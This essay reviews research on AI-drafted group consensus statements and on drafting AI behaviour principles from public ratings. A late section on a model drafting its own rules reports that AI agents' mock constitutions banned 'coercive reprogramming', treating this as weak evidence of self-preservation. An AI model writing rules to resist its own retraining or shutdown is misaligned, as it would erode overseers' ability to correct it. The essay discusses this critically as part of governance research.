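Experts can check whether a note is accurate, but they can't tell a group what its common position on the voting age is, so the success of a draft that expresses an opinion depends mostly on whether the people concerned approve of it. Between 2022 and 2024, three projects had language models draft such statements and asked people to judge them. The first two came from Google DeepMind, and Michiel Bakker, who later worked on Supernotes and the field test on X, co-authored both. The models are now old, but the experiments looked at whether minority views survive in the drafts and whether people change their minds, which research on notes has mostly left out.

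### One statement for a small group

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) put questions such as "Should we lower the speed limit on roads?" to groups of four or five people in the UK. Each person wrote a short opinion. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, used the question and the opinions to write 16 candidate statements. A reward model then predicted how strongly each participant would agree with each candidate, based on that person's opinion. The system showed the group the candidate with the highest average predicted agreement.

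The Supernotes pipeline works in much the same way, but its jurors are based only on past ratings, while this reward model could use the person's opinion on the question.

Participants rated the statements on a seven-point scale of agreement. The study involved 3,211 people, including those whose ratings trained the models. Groups preferred the selected statements to those of a Chinchilla model that was only prompted more than 70% of the time. The advantage was smaller against a trained model that submitted its first draft, and Bakker and colleagues liken it to that in another comparison in the study, which had a win rate of 59%. Choosing by predicted approval therefore seems to have brought a fairly modest gain, as it did for Supernotes.

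The comparison with human writing is weaker evidence. Participants preferred the best AI statement to the best opinion by another group member 65% of the time, but those members had been arguing for their own views rather than looking for a compromise.

The researchers also tested whether the statements were just pleasant to read. For some statements, they secretly left one or two of the group's opinions out of the model's input. People whose opinions were left out agreed with the result about half a point less on the seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same. The statements therefore reflected what the particular participants had written.

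### Criticism and revision

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, added a round of criticism. They named their system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works as follows:

1. Up to five people each write an opinion in private. The language model drafts 16 statements, the reward model predicts how each person would rank them, and a voting rule picks the winner. The system repeats this to produce several winners.
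2. The participants rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
3. Each participant writes a private critique of it.
4. The model drafts new statements from the opinions, the critiques and the earlier winner, and the group votes again.

Participants preferred the revised statement to the first one in 64–68% of cases. This may be because people like a text more when they have put work into it, so the researchers gave another 50 groups some revisions by a model with access to the critiques and some by one without. The groups ranked revisions higher when the model had access to the critiques.

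Tessler and colleagues compared the system with human mediators in 75 groups of six, each with one member chosen at random to mediate. The other members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. Neither the AI nor the mediators received critiques in this test. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they were amateurs, so the result doesn't show that the system would beat a professional. The AI's statements were also longer (126 words on average, compared with 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

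Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured this by subtracting the smaller share of a group from the larger one, so a group split four to one scores 60 points and a group split three to two scores 20. The average score rose by about eight points over a session, which is equivalent to one person joining the majority in every fifth group.

In a control condition, 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and their groups didn't converge. These participants never talked, so the result doesn't show that people need an AI mediator to move closer together. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), live discussion narrowed the distance between a group's most extreme opinions in every condition, and narrowed it most in groups that had prepared with an AI. The DeepMind team also found, in an exploratory analysis, that views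 converged about as much when the human mediator's statement won. Collecting private opinions and drafting a shared statement may therefore matter more than who writes the draft.

The main concern about such shifts is that the model might be steering them. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the UK population, opinions moved in the same direction across groups on five of nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison, for example, rose from 60% to 75%. The researchers found no significant link between the slant of the statements and the direction in which groups moved (p = 0.15), but a weak link could easily go undetected in an assembly of this size.

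### Several statements for a population

A single statement may hide a disagreement that readers should know about. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) therefore had a model write a set of statements, each meant to represent an equal share of the population. In an August 2024 pilot, 100 US residents described their views on abortion in detail and rated five example statements. OpenAI's GPT-4o drafted statements from summaries of these answers and predicted how each person would rate the drafts.

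To produce five statements for 100 people, the procedure looks for a statement that 20 of them would all rate highly. It assigns that statement to the 20 who like it most, then repeats the process with the remaining 80. Fish and colleagues prove that this procedure satisfies a condition they call balanced justified representation. Under this condition, no group of 20 or more people would all rate some other statement above a certain level while all rating their assigned statements below it.

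*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* described this method in 2025 as the only one so far with a provable guarantee of representation. But the proof assumes that the model finds the best statement and predicts ratings perfectly. GPT-4o correctly predicted which of two ratings was higher about 87% of the time.

A new sample of 100 people then rated the results, along with five comparison statements that GPT-4o had written from all the answers in a single step.

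| | Full procedure | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| People represented "excellently" or "exceptionally" | 84 | 78 |
| Average rating of the assigned statement (0 to 6) | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| People represented less than "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Largest group that could object to the set | 5 | 9 |

Each of the 84 people approved only the one statement matched to them, not the whole set. The researchers had matched everyone to a statement in the way that made the average rating as high as possible. Across all ten statements, the average rating was only 2.74. The lead over the single prompt is also small, at a net six people out of 100. Both sets did well on the last row, since an objection would need 20 people, but the researchers could check each set only against the statements in the other.

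A follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), accounts for the length of statements. A report that gives equal space to a view held by 90% of people and one held by 10% can mislead readers even if it states both fairly, so the newer method gives each view space in proportion to its support.

### How the rules choose among drafts

These projects combine individual approval in different ways, and none uses the rule that X applies to notes. To show how the methods differ, take an invented example in which 70 people have a rater factor of +1 and 30 have a factor of −1. Within each group, everyone gives a particular draft the same approval, from 0 to 1. As in the earlier examples, μ is 0.5, all raters are equally lenient and the penalties are left out.

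| Draft | Group of 70 | Group of 30 | Average | Lowest | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | **0.69** | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.4 | **0.15** |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | **0.6** | 0.10 |

A has the highest welfare sum, which is the total of everyone's approval, and so also the highest average. Bakker and colleagues used this measure in their main experiments. They also tried a rule, following the philosopher John Rawls, that counts only the approval of the least satisfied person, and C ranks highest under that rule.

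The bridging score picks B, although most people don't much like it, because the 30 count for as much as the 70 and strong approval from one camp can make up for lukewarm approval from the other. The threshold protects readers from drafts like B. For a score of 0.40 in this example, the two camps' approval must add up to 1.8, so neither can be below 0.8. X would show none of the three drafts, while a system that has to return a group statement would still pick one.

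The Habermas Machine combines rankings using the Schulze method, which selects a draft if it beats every other draft head to head. Here, A wins each comparison by 70 votes to 30. A would still win if the larger group's approval of it fell to 0.65 and the smaller group's to zero, but the welfare sum would then favour C. Rankings can therefore favour a majority more than a sum does.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) later explained in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* why the team moved away from summing scores. Summing assumes that one person's strength of feeling can be compared with another's, and it rewards people who exaggerate. The Schulze method also keeps near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which is useful when one model writes all the drafts.

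If two statements can be chosen, the procedure by Fish and colleagues would first pick A, which 50 people like very much. That leaves 20 people from the larger group and all 30 from the smaller one. The procedure would then pick C, because its lowest rating among these 50 people is higher than any other draft's. The smaller group doesn't get B, its favourite, because 30 people are too few to be entitled to one of the two statements on their own.

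In practice, the choice of rule may matter less than the example suggests. Bakker and colleagues compared three welfare functions and found no reliable differences in the ratings. In the only result that stood out, drafts selected for average approval did better with the least satisfied member than drafts selected to satisfy that member. Perhaps 16 drafts written by one model from the same few opinions are rarely as different as A, B and C.

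The number and variety of drafts may deserve more attention. The Habermas Machine produces 16 drafts per round of simulated voting, and people then rank four winners. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) examines whether this is enough to find common ground. If one in 100 of the model's drafts would suit everybody, a batch of 16 would contain such a draft about 15% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁶), and four batches together about 47% of the time. The draft would also have to win the simulated vote, which depends on the reward model, before people could rank it.

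### Whether minority views survive

Tessler and colleagues measured how much weight the drafts gave to each side. They converted every text to numbers and placed it on a line from "disagree" to "agree". In groups that disagreed, the minority made up 29% of members on average, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. In the statements revised after the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. The researchers think that the minority criticized a first statement close to the majority's view, and that the model then revised it towards the minority's view.

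This is encouraging, but a statement's position on a line doesn't show whether it includes the minority's reasons. Outside judges saw no significant difference between AI and human statements in whether they included the minority view. People also drifted towards the majority despite the extra weight. The majority grew in 29–32% of discussions and the minority in 20–26%.

The result also comes from groups of five. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers had several models summarise 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, and asked each participant whether they thought their own view was a minority one. Every model represented the people who said yes less well than everyone else.

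Tessler and colleagues warn in the 2026 paper that seeking endorsement from very large groups might produce short, bland statements, much as Li and colleagues fear for notes. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then combining the statements ten at a time. People could inspect each step, but a view held by one person in ten would have about one supporter at each table and might disappear from most tables in the first round.

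Larger groups also take up more of people's time. In *Habermolt* (2026), AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users so that users don't have to read, write and come back as a discussion develops. This saves time, but it replaces users' judgement with a prediction of it.

For notes, the most useful finding is probably the effect of the critiques, because the writer can learn from them what a dissenting rater would accept. Collaborative Notes are the closest equivalent on X, though Grok filters out most value judgements. The Habermas Machine had no such filter. It also doesn't check facts, so a fact-checking system can't simply copy it. A group with false beliefs can end up with a false statement that everyone endorses.

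### Whether agreement lasts

Critics object that agreement is the wrong thing to maximise. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted deliberation to be engineered towards consensus, and Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of target, training data and voting rule builds in a view of what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection, writing that people may endorse a statement because it describes a disagreement fairly, without giving up their own side.

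Their survey results fit that reading. Participants said in 60% of discussions that their view hadn't changed, yet in 67% they chose the final group statement over their own original text as the best expression of their current view. This is good news for notes, since a rater has to accept the wording of a correction but doesn't have to change political sides.

It is unclear how long such acceptance lasts. Tessler and colleagues surveyed people immediately before and after each session, and the citizens' assembly discussed new questions each week. An eight-point shift after an hour could disappear by the next morning. In 2026 the team still called it an open question whether people would stand by a proposal in the long run without the trust they build by meeting. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, makes the related criticism that AI should strengthen the human relationships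 in deliberation.

Even a change that participants report straight away may not show up in their answers. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) tested a different system, which combined an AI interviewer with a display of other people's views. Participants said they had learned something and shifted slightly, but their measured support for the policies was the same before and after.

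## Using the same division of labour to draft principles for AI behaviour

Li and colleagues end their paper on AI note writers by suggesting that Community Notes could become "a potential foundation for pluralistic AI alignment", as they expect personal AI assistants to tailor more and more of what each person reads. Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems for people whose values conflict, instead of for one set of values. The paper doesn't explain how raters would move from approving notes to approving rules for AI, but other researchers have tried parts of this.

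Behaviour principles are written statements of how an AI system should act. Some developers train models on them directly. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of principles called a constitution. AI feedback based on the same list then replaces much of the human feedback in training.

### Earlier trials

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had members of the public write a list of principles for AI behaviour. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 US adults wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a platform where people vote on each other's statements. The researchers then removed duplicate, nonsensical and irrelevant statements, which left 275.

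Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their votes, and the researchers ranked the statements by "group-aware consensus":

consensus = share of group 1 that agrees × share of group 2 that agrees

The cut-off was 0.723, so if both groups liked a statement equally, about 85% of each had to agree with it. The researchers chose this cut-off only because it gave them 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.

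A statement could fail in this process despite majority support, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) isn't quite right to object that the process is a kind of majority rule. The larger group had about 65% of the people. If 95% of them and 50% of the smaller group had agreed with a statement, it would have had 79% support overall but a consensus score of only 0.475, and it would have failed. However, the formula does not protect a minority too small to form its own group.

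People, not AI, wrote these principles. The researchers merged similar statements by hand and turned them into instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Participants never voted on the merged text. A model trained on it showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's constitution, and did equally well in language and maths.

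A project from the same year is closer to Community Notes. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, developed policies for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccines and wars. For each policy, 250 to 300 people learned about the topic, wrote opinions and voted on some of the others. Software estimated the missing votes, scored each opinion by its support in the demographic group that liked it least, and picked the highest-scoring ones. GPT-4 turned these into clauses, which experts and a second public group helped to revise. About 1,000 people then voted on the result. Overall support was 75–81%, and support was at least 70% in every demographic group. But voters had only one version of each policy to vote on.

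OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a different arrangement. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of several sensitive prompts and explained their choices. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published document on how its models should behave, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. Where the rankings differed most, a model or a researcher proposed changes to the Spec. Internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. The participants ranked the example answers but did not see the proposed changes.

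In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) had language models condense people's stated values, and their reasons for preferring certain answers, into ten principles. A small panel then compared these principles with a constitution that a model had inferred from preferences alone.

| | Who drafted the rules | What people judged | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
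| Community Notes (for comparison) | People and AI | Each finished note | Raters, through the scoring algorithm |
| Huang and colleagues | Participants, with rewording by researchers | The original statements | Researchers |
| Konya and colleagues | GPT-4, with revisions by people | The finished policy and its clauses | No one; the policies were a demonstration |
| OpenAI | A model or a researcher | Sample answers | OpenAI |
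| Bell and colleagues | Language models | Finished principles | No one; the principles were only candidates |

None of these projects let the public decide by vote among many AI drafts. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the wider field, concludes that developers have explored democratic methods but don't seem to have adopted them meaningfully.

### One disputed question, step by step

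A full version of the process could have six steps:

1. A representative group of people look at sample conversations and write statements about what the assistant should do.
2. Several AI drafters, and any people who want to, turn these statements into candidate principles.
3. A model predicts how people in each camp would rate each draft.
4. Filters remove duplicates, drafts that conflict with the law or fixed safety rules, and drafts too vague to apply.
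5. New people from all camps rate the remaining drafts and judge whether sample answers comply with them.
6. A named body adopts, revises or rejects each draft and publishes its reasons.

Suppose a developer wants a rule for conversations about abortion (all numbers in this example are invented). Of 1,000 participants, some want the assistant to defend a woman's right to choose, and others want it to say that abortion ends a human life. Their ratings of each other's statements divide them into two camps, one mostly for legal abortion and one mostly against. Many in both camps also say they don't want a chatbot to lecture them. A shared principle is possible only because people who will never agree about abortion may still agree about how an assistant should discuss it.

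Three AI drafters then write 100 principles each. The developer scores each principle with the Community Notes equation. With the same simplifications as in the earlier examples, the score is the average of the two camps' approval, minus 0.5.

| Draft | Predicted approval, camp for | Predicted approval, camp against | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Defend the right to abortion if asked for an opinion | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
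| B: Be balanced and respectful | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| C: Decline to discuss abortion | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| D: Give each side's best arguments, state the medical facts and don't pick a side | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| E: Answer practical questions, such as where to find a clinic, without moral arguments | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.22 |

Draft B wins because it has almost no content. To catch such drafts, the developer has five models judge whether each of 30 sample answers complies with a draft, and requires them to be unanimous on at least 24. They are unanimous on 26 answers for draft D but only 12 for draft B, so the developer rejects B. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses a similar test, with five open models and 1,000 scenarios, to find the most ambiguous rules.

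The developer sends D to real raters, 300 new people from each camp. It also sends them E, because it needs some rule for practical questions, and C, which it picks at random from the low-scoring drafts to check whether wrong predictions are making it discard good ones.

| Draft | Real approval, camp for | Real approval, camp against | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
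| E | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| D, revised | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.44 |

The predictor was right about C but overestimated D, as one would expect for a draft selected from 300. The raters' comments explain why D scored lower than predicted. Some in the first camp feared that a woman asking for a clinic's opening hours would get a moral debate. Some in the second feared that the assistant would present disputed medical claims as settled. A drafter therefore limits the rule to questions about whether abortion is right or wrong, and adds that the assistant must say where the evidence is disputed. With 300 raters per camp, the margin of error on the new score is about 0.02, so the revised draft clearly passes a threshold of 0.40. The developer adopts it and sets a date for review.

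The second camp never accepts E, and rewording won't help because the camps want different things. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) suggest marking such provisions as "contested". A constitution would then contain a main version and a minority version of each, with equal standing. The minority version here might have the assistant mention adoption as well. Beltoft and her co-authors want the same body to draft both, because otherwise the minority's text is likely to be worse written.

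The failure of E also shows how principles differ from notes. Readers don't see a note that fails, but after a principle fails, someone will still ask the assistant for a clinic's address, and it will answer in whatever way its earlier training makes likely. A strict threshold therefore protects the developer's existing choices. According to Beltoft and colleagues, the model can handle a contested provision by presenting the range of views, using the main version as a default with the minority version as a setting, or referring the matter to a person. The developer could also adopt a temporary default that expires unless raters approve it.

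The threshold deserves more debate than it would probably get. On the scale used here, 0.40 means 90% average approval across the two camps. The policies by Konya and colleagues had 75–81% support, so they would score only about 0.25 to 0.31 if both camps liked them equally.

### Rules for drafters and raters

Predicted ratings are good enough to sort drafts but not to approve them. Human raters scored the Supernotes lower than the simulated jury had predicted. Bell and colleagues write that the automatic scores in their own system "should not be interpreted as valid expressions of support from stakeholders". *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) explores a compromise in which a model estimates a whole group's preferences from the answers of a sample. This might let a developer ask fewer people about routine drafts. But a principle can affect millions of conversations, so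 it makes little sense to save money by skipping the final vote of a few hundred people.

The number of drafts people can judge depends on how long each one takes to rate. In the Polis exercise, participants voted on at least 30 short statements before adding their own, but a draft with ten sample answers might take five minutes to rate. A thousand people who each gave half an hour would then produce 6,000 ratings, enough for ten drafts with 600 ratings each. Rating all 300 drafts in the example this thoroughly would take 30,000 people. The shortlist is therefore necessary, and whoever compiles it has the same agenda-setting power as AI note writers on X. Publishing all 300 drafts with their predicted scores would at least let outsiders check the ones raters never saw.

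The evidence on notes doesn't settle whether raters should know who drafted a principle. Hiding authorship during rating and publishing it afterwards seems the best starting point, since it keeps raters from voting on the author instead of the text. Raters should still know that some drafts come from AI and some may come from the developer. A developer could also show an AI label to a random half of raters to measure the label's effect.

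Anyone may enter an AI writer on X, but X's own system came to supply about half of the visible notes. Such concentration would matter more for principles because models differ in the topics they cover. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), several families of models drafted constitutions, and the share of clauses on one theme ranged from 12% to 50%. Principles from a single drafter would reflect that drafter's choice of topics. The organisers should limit the share of drafts per owner instead of per account, and let people submit drafts on the same terms as AI writers. They should also assign the questions, because a quota based on success, like X's, would encourage drafters to avoid contentious topics such as abortion and write about easier ones such as politeness.

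A system that anyone can join also needs protection against organised groups. Li and colleagues propose privacy-preserving checks that each rating account belongs to a different person. In computer simulations by Beltoft and colleagues, a constitution stayed stable even when half of the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as people acting in good faith held 75% of the seats on the deciding committee. The protection therefore depends largely on who appoints the committee.

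The last choice is whether drafters may train on the ratings. X's terms appear to bar outside developers from training large models on them, though its own team has done so. For principles, the fairest rule would be to give everyone the same access and release the ratings only after each round closes. Training on approval makes drafts blander, like draft B, so the vagueness filter would have to become stricter over time. A person's ratings of principles about abortion can reveal their politics or religion, so it would be better to publish totals for each camp than individual records.

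### No source to check

A rater who doubts a note can check the source it links to, but no source can show that an assistant should stay neutral on abortion. If raters on both sides approve a bad principle, there may be no outside evidence to correct them.

Part of the problem goes away if the public judges the aims and experts judge the means. In *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 used statements from the public to draft objectives for conversations about mental health. Experts refined the objectives, and the public voted on them. Seven mental health experts then settled on rules likely to achieve the objectives, including some rules that GPT-4 had first drafted. Support for the objectives was 96–98%, compared with 76% for an earlier mental health policy that combined aims and means. In the abortion example, physicians could check whether the assistant gets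 the medical facts right, and the public could decide whether it should take sides.

An obvious explanation for the higher support, which the researchers partly give, is that people agree more easily on an objective than on a policy. Few people oppose keeping a user in crisis safe, so the disagreement moves to the rules, where seven experts have the most influence and the public has no vote. Some questions, such as whether neutrality on abortion is fair, also have no empirical part that a physician could answer.

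Broad approval also can't protect people who are missing from the vote or too few to form a camp. Beltoft and colleagues would therefore treat commitments based on human rights as settled from the start. A light automatic check for conflicts with human rights isn't enough. When Konya and colleagues had GPT-4 compare their policies with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, it found no conflicts but labelled 73–87% of the comparisons neutral.

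### Too few past ratings

The Supernotes predictor learned from 2.1 million ratings of notes, about 55 times the 38,252 votes that the Polis exercise produced. Ratings of principles may also be harder to predict, because who agrees with whom can change with the subject. Two people on opposite sides of the abortion debate may agree completely about privacy, so a single rater factor would fit them badly.

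Any large AI developer could afford to collect more ratings. Participants in each of the 2023 policy exercises cast nearly 100,000 votes and were paid about $10,000 in total. At that rate, 2.1 million votes would cost around $210,000. Until those votes are collected, the predictor could use people's written opinions on the question, as the Habermas Machine did. A small first round of real ratings would show whether its predictions are accurate.

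### A developer's model drafting its own rules

This already happens to some extent. Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes that the document credits "several Claude models" alongside five employees, and says the models often supplied first-draft text. The article treats this as an early case of an AI system writing rules for itself.

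Both the company and the model have conflicts of interest. The company may benefit more from some rules than others, such as those that make the assistant more engaging or reduce the risk of lawsuits. The model's drafts may also favour its existing dispositions, because its training shaped its standard for a reasonable draft. If such a draft becomes the basis for training the next model, the bias can persist without anyone choosing it. In *Can AI agents make law?*, the models' constitutions included bans on "coercive reprogramming" and "mind control". The setting, a mock convention of AI agents, may have encouraged such clauses, so they are weak evidence of self-interest. But a developer that needs to be able to retrain its model would want to notice them.

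In a final vote, the public can reject a draft that openly favours the company, but it can't choose an option that was never drafted. One company can also control many steps of the process. In the collective alignment project, OpenAI selected the prompts, generated the answers, built the model that interpreted the Spec, drafted the changes and decided which to adopt. It was open about this, and acknowledged that a process with many automated parts may not offer enough legitimacy.

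Rival drafters reduce one company's influence, but they are only a partial remedy because all AI companies may prefer rules that keep users talking. It would help more if an independent body ran the predictor and the filters and compiled the shortlist. The developer's model probably shouldn't draft principles on some subjects, such as what the assistant says about the company's competitors or how it responds when people want to retrain it or shut it down. On most other subjects, including abortion, the model's drafts could compete with the rest.

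### Approving a sentence and applying it

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that people may support abstract rules without having thought them through, and that their support can depend on the wording. For example, "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users" mean much the same, but people may not endorse them equally. The paper suggests testing such pairs, which would be easy to add to the rating step.

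Bell and colleagues found that rating principles one at a time can miss important differences between whole constitutions. When people rated principles individually, they gave those from both constitutions about 4.5 out of 5 for personal use, with no significant difference. When 51 other people compared the complete constitutions, about 80% preferred the one based on stated reasons and values. The researchers then trained a small model on each constitution and gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. They judged that 11% of answers from the model trained on the preferred constitution contained harmful or violent suggestions, compared with 37% from the other model.

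Popular statements can also conflict with each other. The Polis data included both "AI should always be intensely honest" and "AI should always take people's feelings into account". Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model, and they say that handling them needs much more human input. Ordinary surveys may not provide that input. The *Apertus* (2025) project, which built an open Swiss language model, asked people to rank the eleven articles of its charter by importance. They ranked the article on resolving conflicts between values among the lowest, although it matters most for a question like abortion.

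The best reply is to have people rate cases as well as principles. To take invented figures, suppose 93% of each camp approves of a rule that the assistant must "stay neutral", and both camps then judge an answer that calls the fetus a "baby". If 20% of one camp and 75% of the other think the answer complies, their approval of the rule concealed a disagreement about what it requires. The test is simple, and OpenAI's participants have already shown that people can judge sample answers. Each principle could then come with a set of rulings that both camps accept, and these rulings would also guide the model's training.

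Even then, the trained model may not follow the rule. When *C3AI* (2025) appeared, researchers had not investigated how closely a model trained on a constitution follows individual principles in it. The adopted rule on abortion would therefore need a further check, in which new raters from both camps judge the trained model's answers.

*Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) describes Anthropic's January constitution as 79 pages that explain why Claude should behave in certain ways, in place of the earlier short list. Raters can't sensibly vote on such a document sentence by sentence, because the reasons depend on each other. The process described here fits specific defaults better, such as what to do when someone asks whether abortion is wrong.

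### Human drafting and deliberation

An alternative is to let people write the principles and use AI only to summarise. Each principle can then be traced to something a person said, which makes it easier to challenge. A developer may also find it harder to insert its own preferences.

But summarising is close to drafting. To condense fifty statements about abortion into one, a model has to decide which qualifications to drop, and that can change who would approve. Human editors have the same power. In the Polis exercise, the researchers removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because changing a constitution wouldn't give the model any means of reporting it. That was sensible, but the participants had no say in it. A summary therefore needs a vote on its final wording as much as an AI draft does. If the summarising model has to cite the statements behind each phrase, raters can also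 see what it left out.

Having participants deliberate before they rate addresses a more basic problem. Most people have a view on abortion, but few have thought about what a chatbot should tell a stranger about it. Quick ratings may record first impressions, and a predictor trained on them will learn to imitate those impressions. Huang and colleagues suggest that discussion among participants could produce a more reflective public voice, and OpenAI says its own method needs more time for deliberation. In the 2023 policy exercises, the share of people who supported a policy rose after they had evaluated its individual clauses. This suggests even brief reflection changes votes, although it doesn't show that the later votes were wiser.

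Konya and colleagues estimate that a citizens' assembly can take months and cost hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, while their online process took two weeks. A developer with several hundred principles to settle can't convene an assembly for each, but it could convene one for the few questions where the camps still disagree most, such as draft E, before asking any model for another draft. The assembly might find a compromise that no drafter had considered, or decide to keep both versions.
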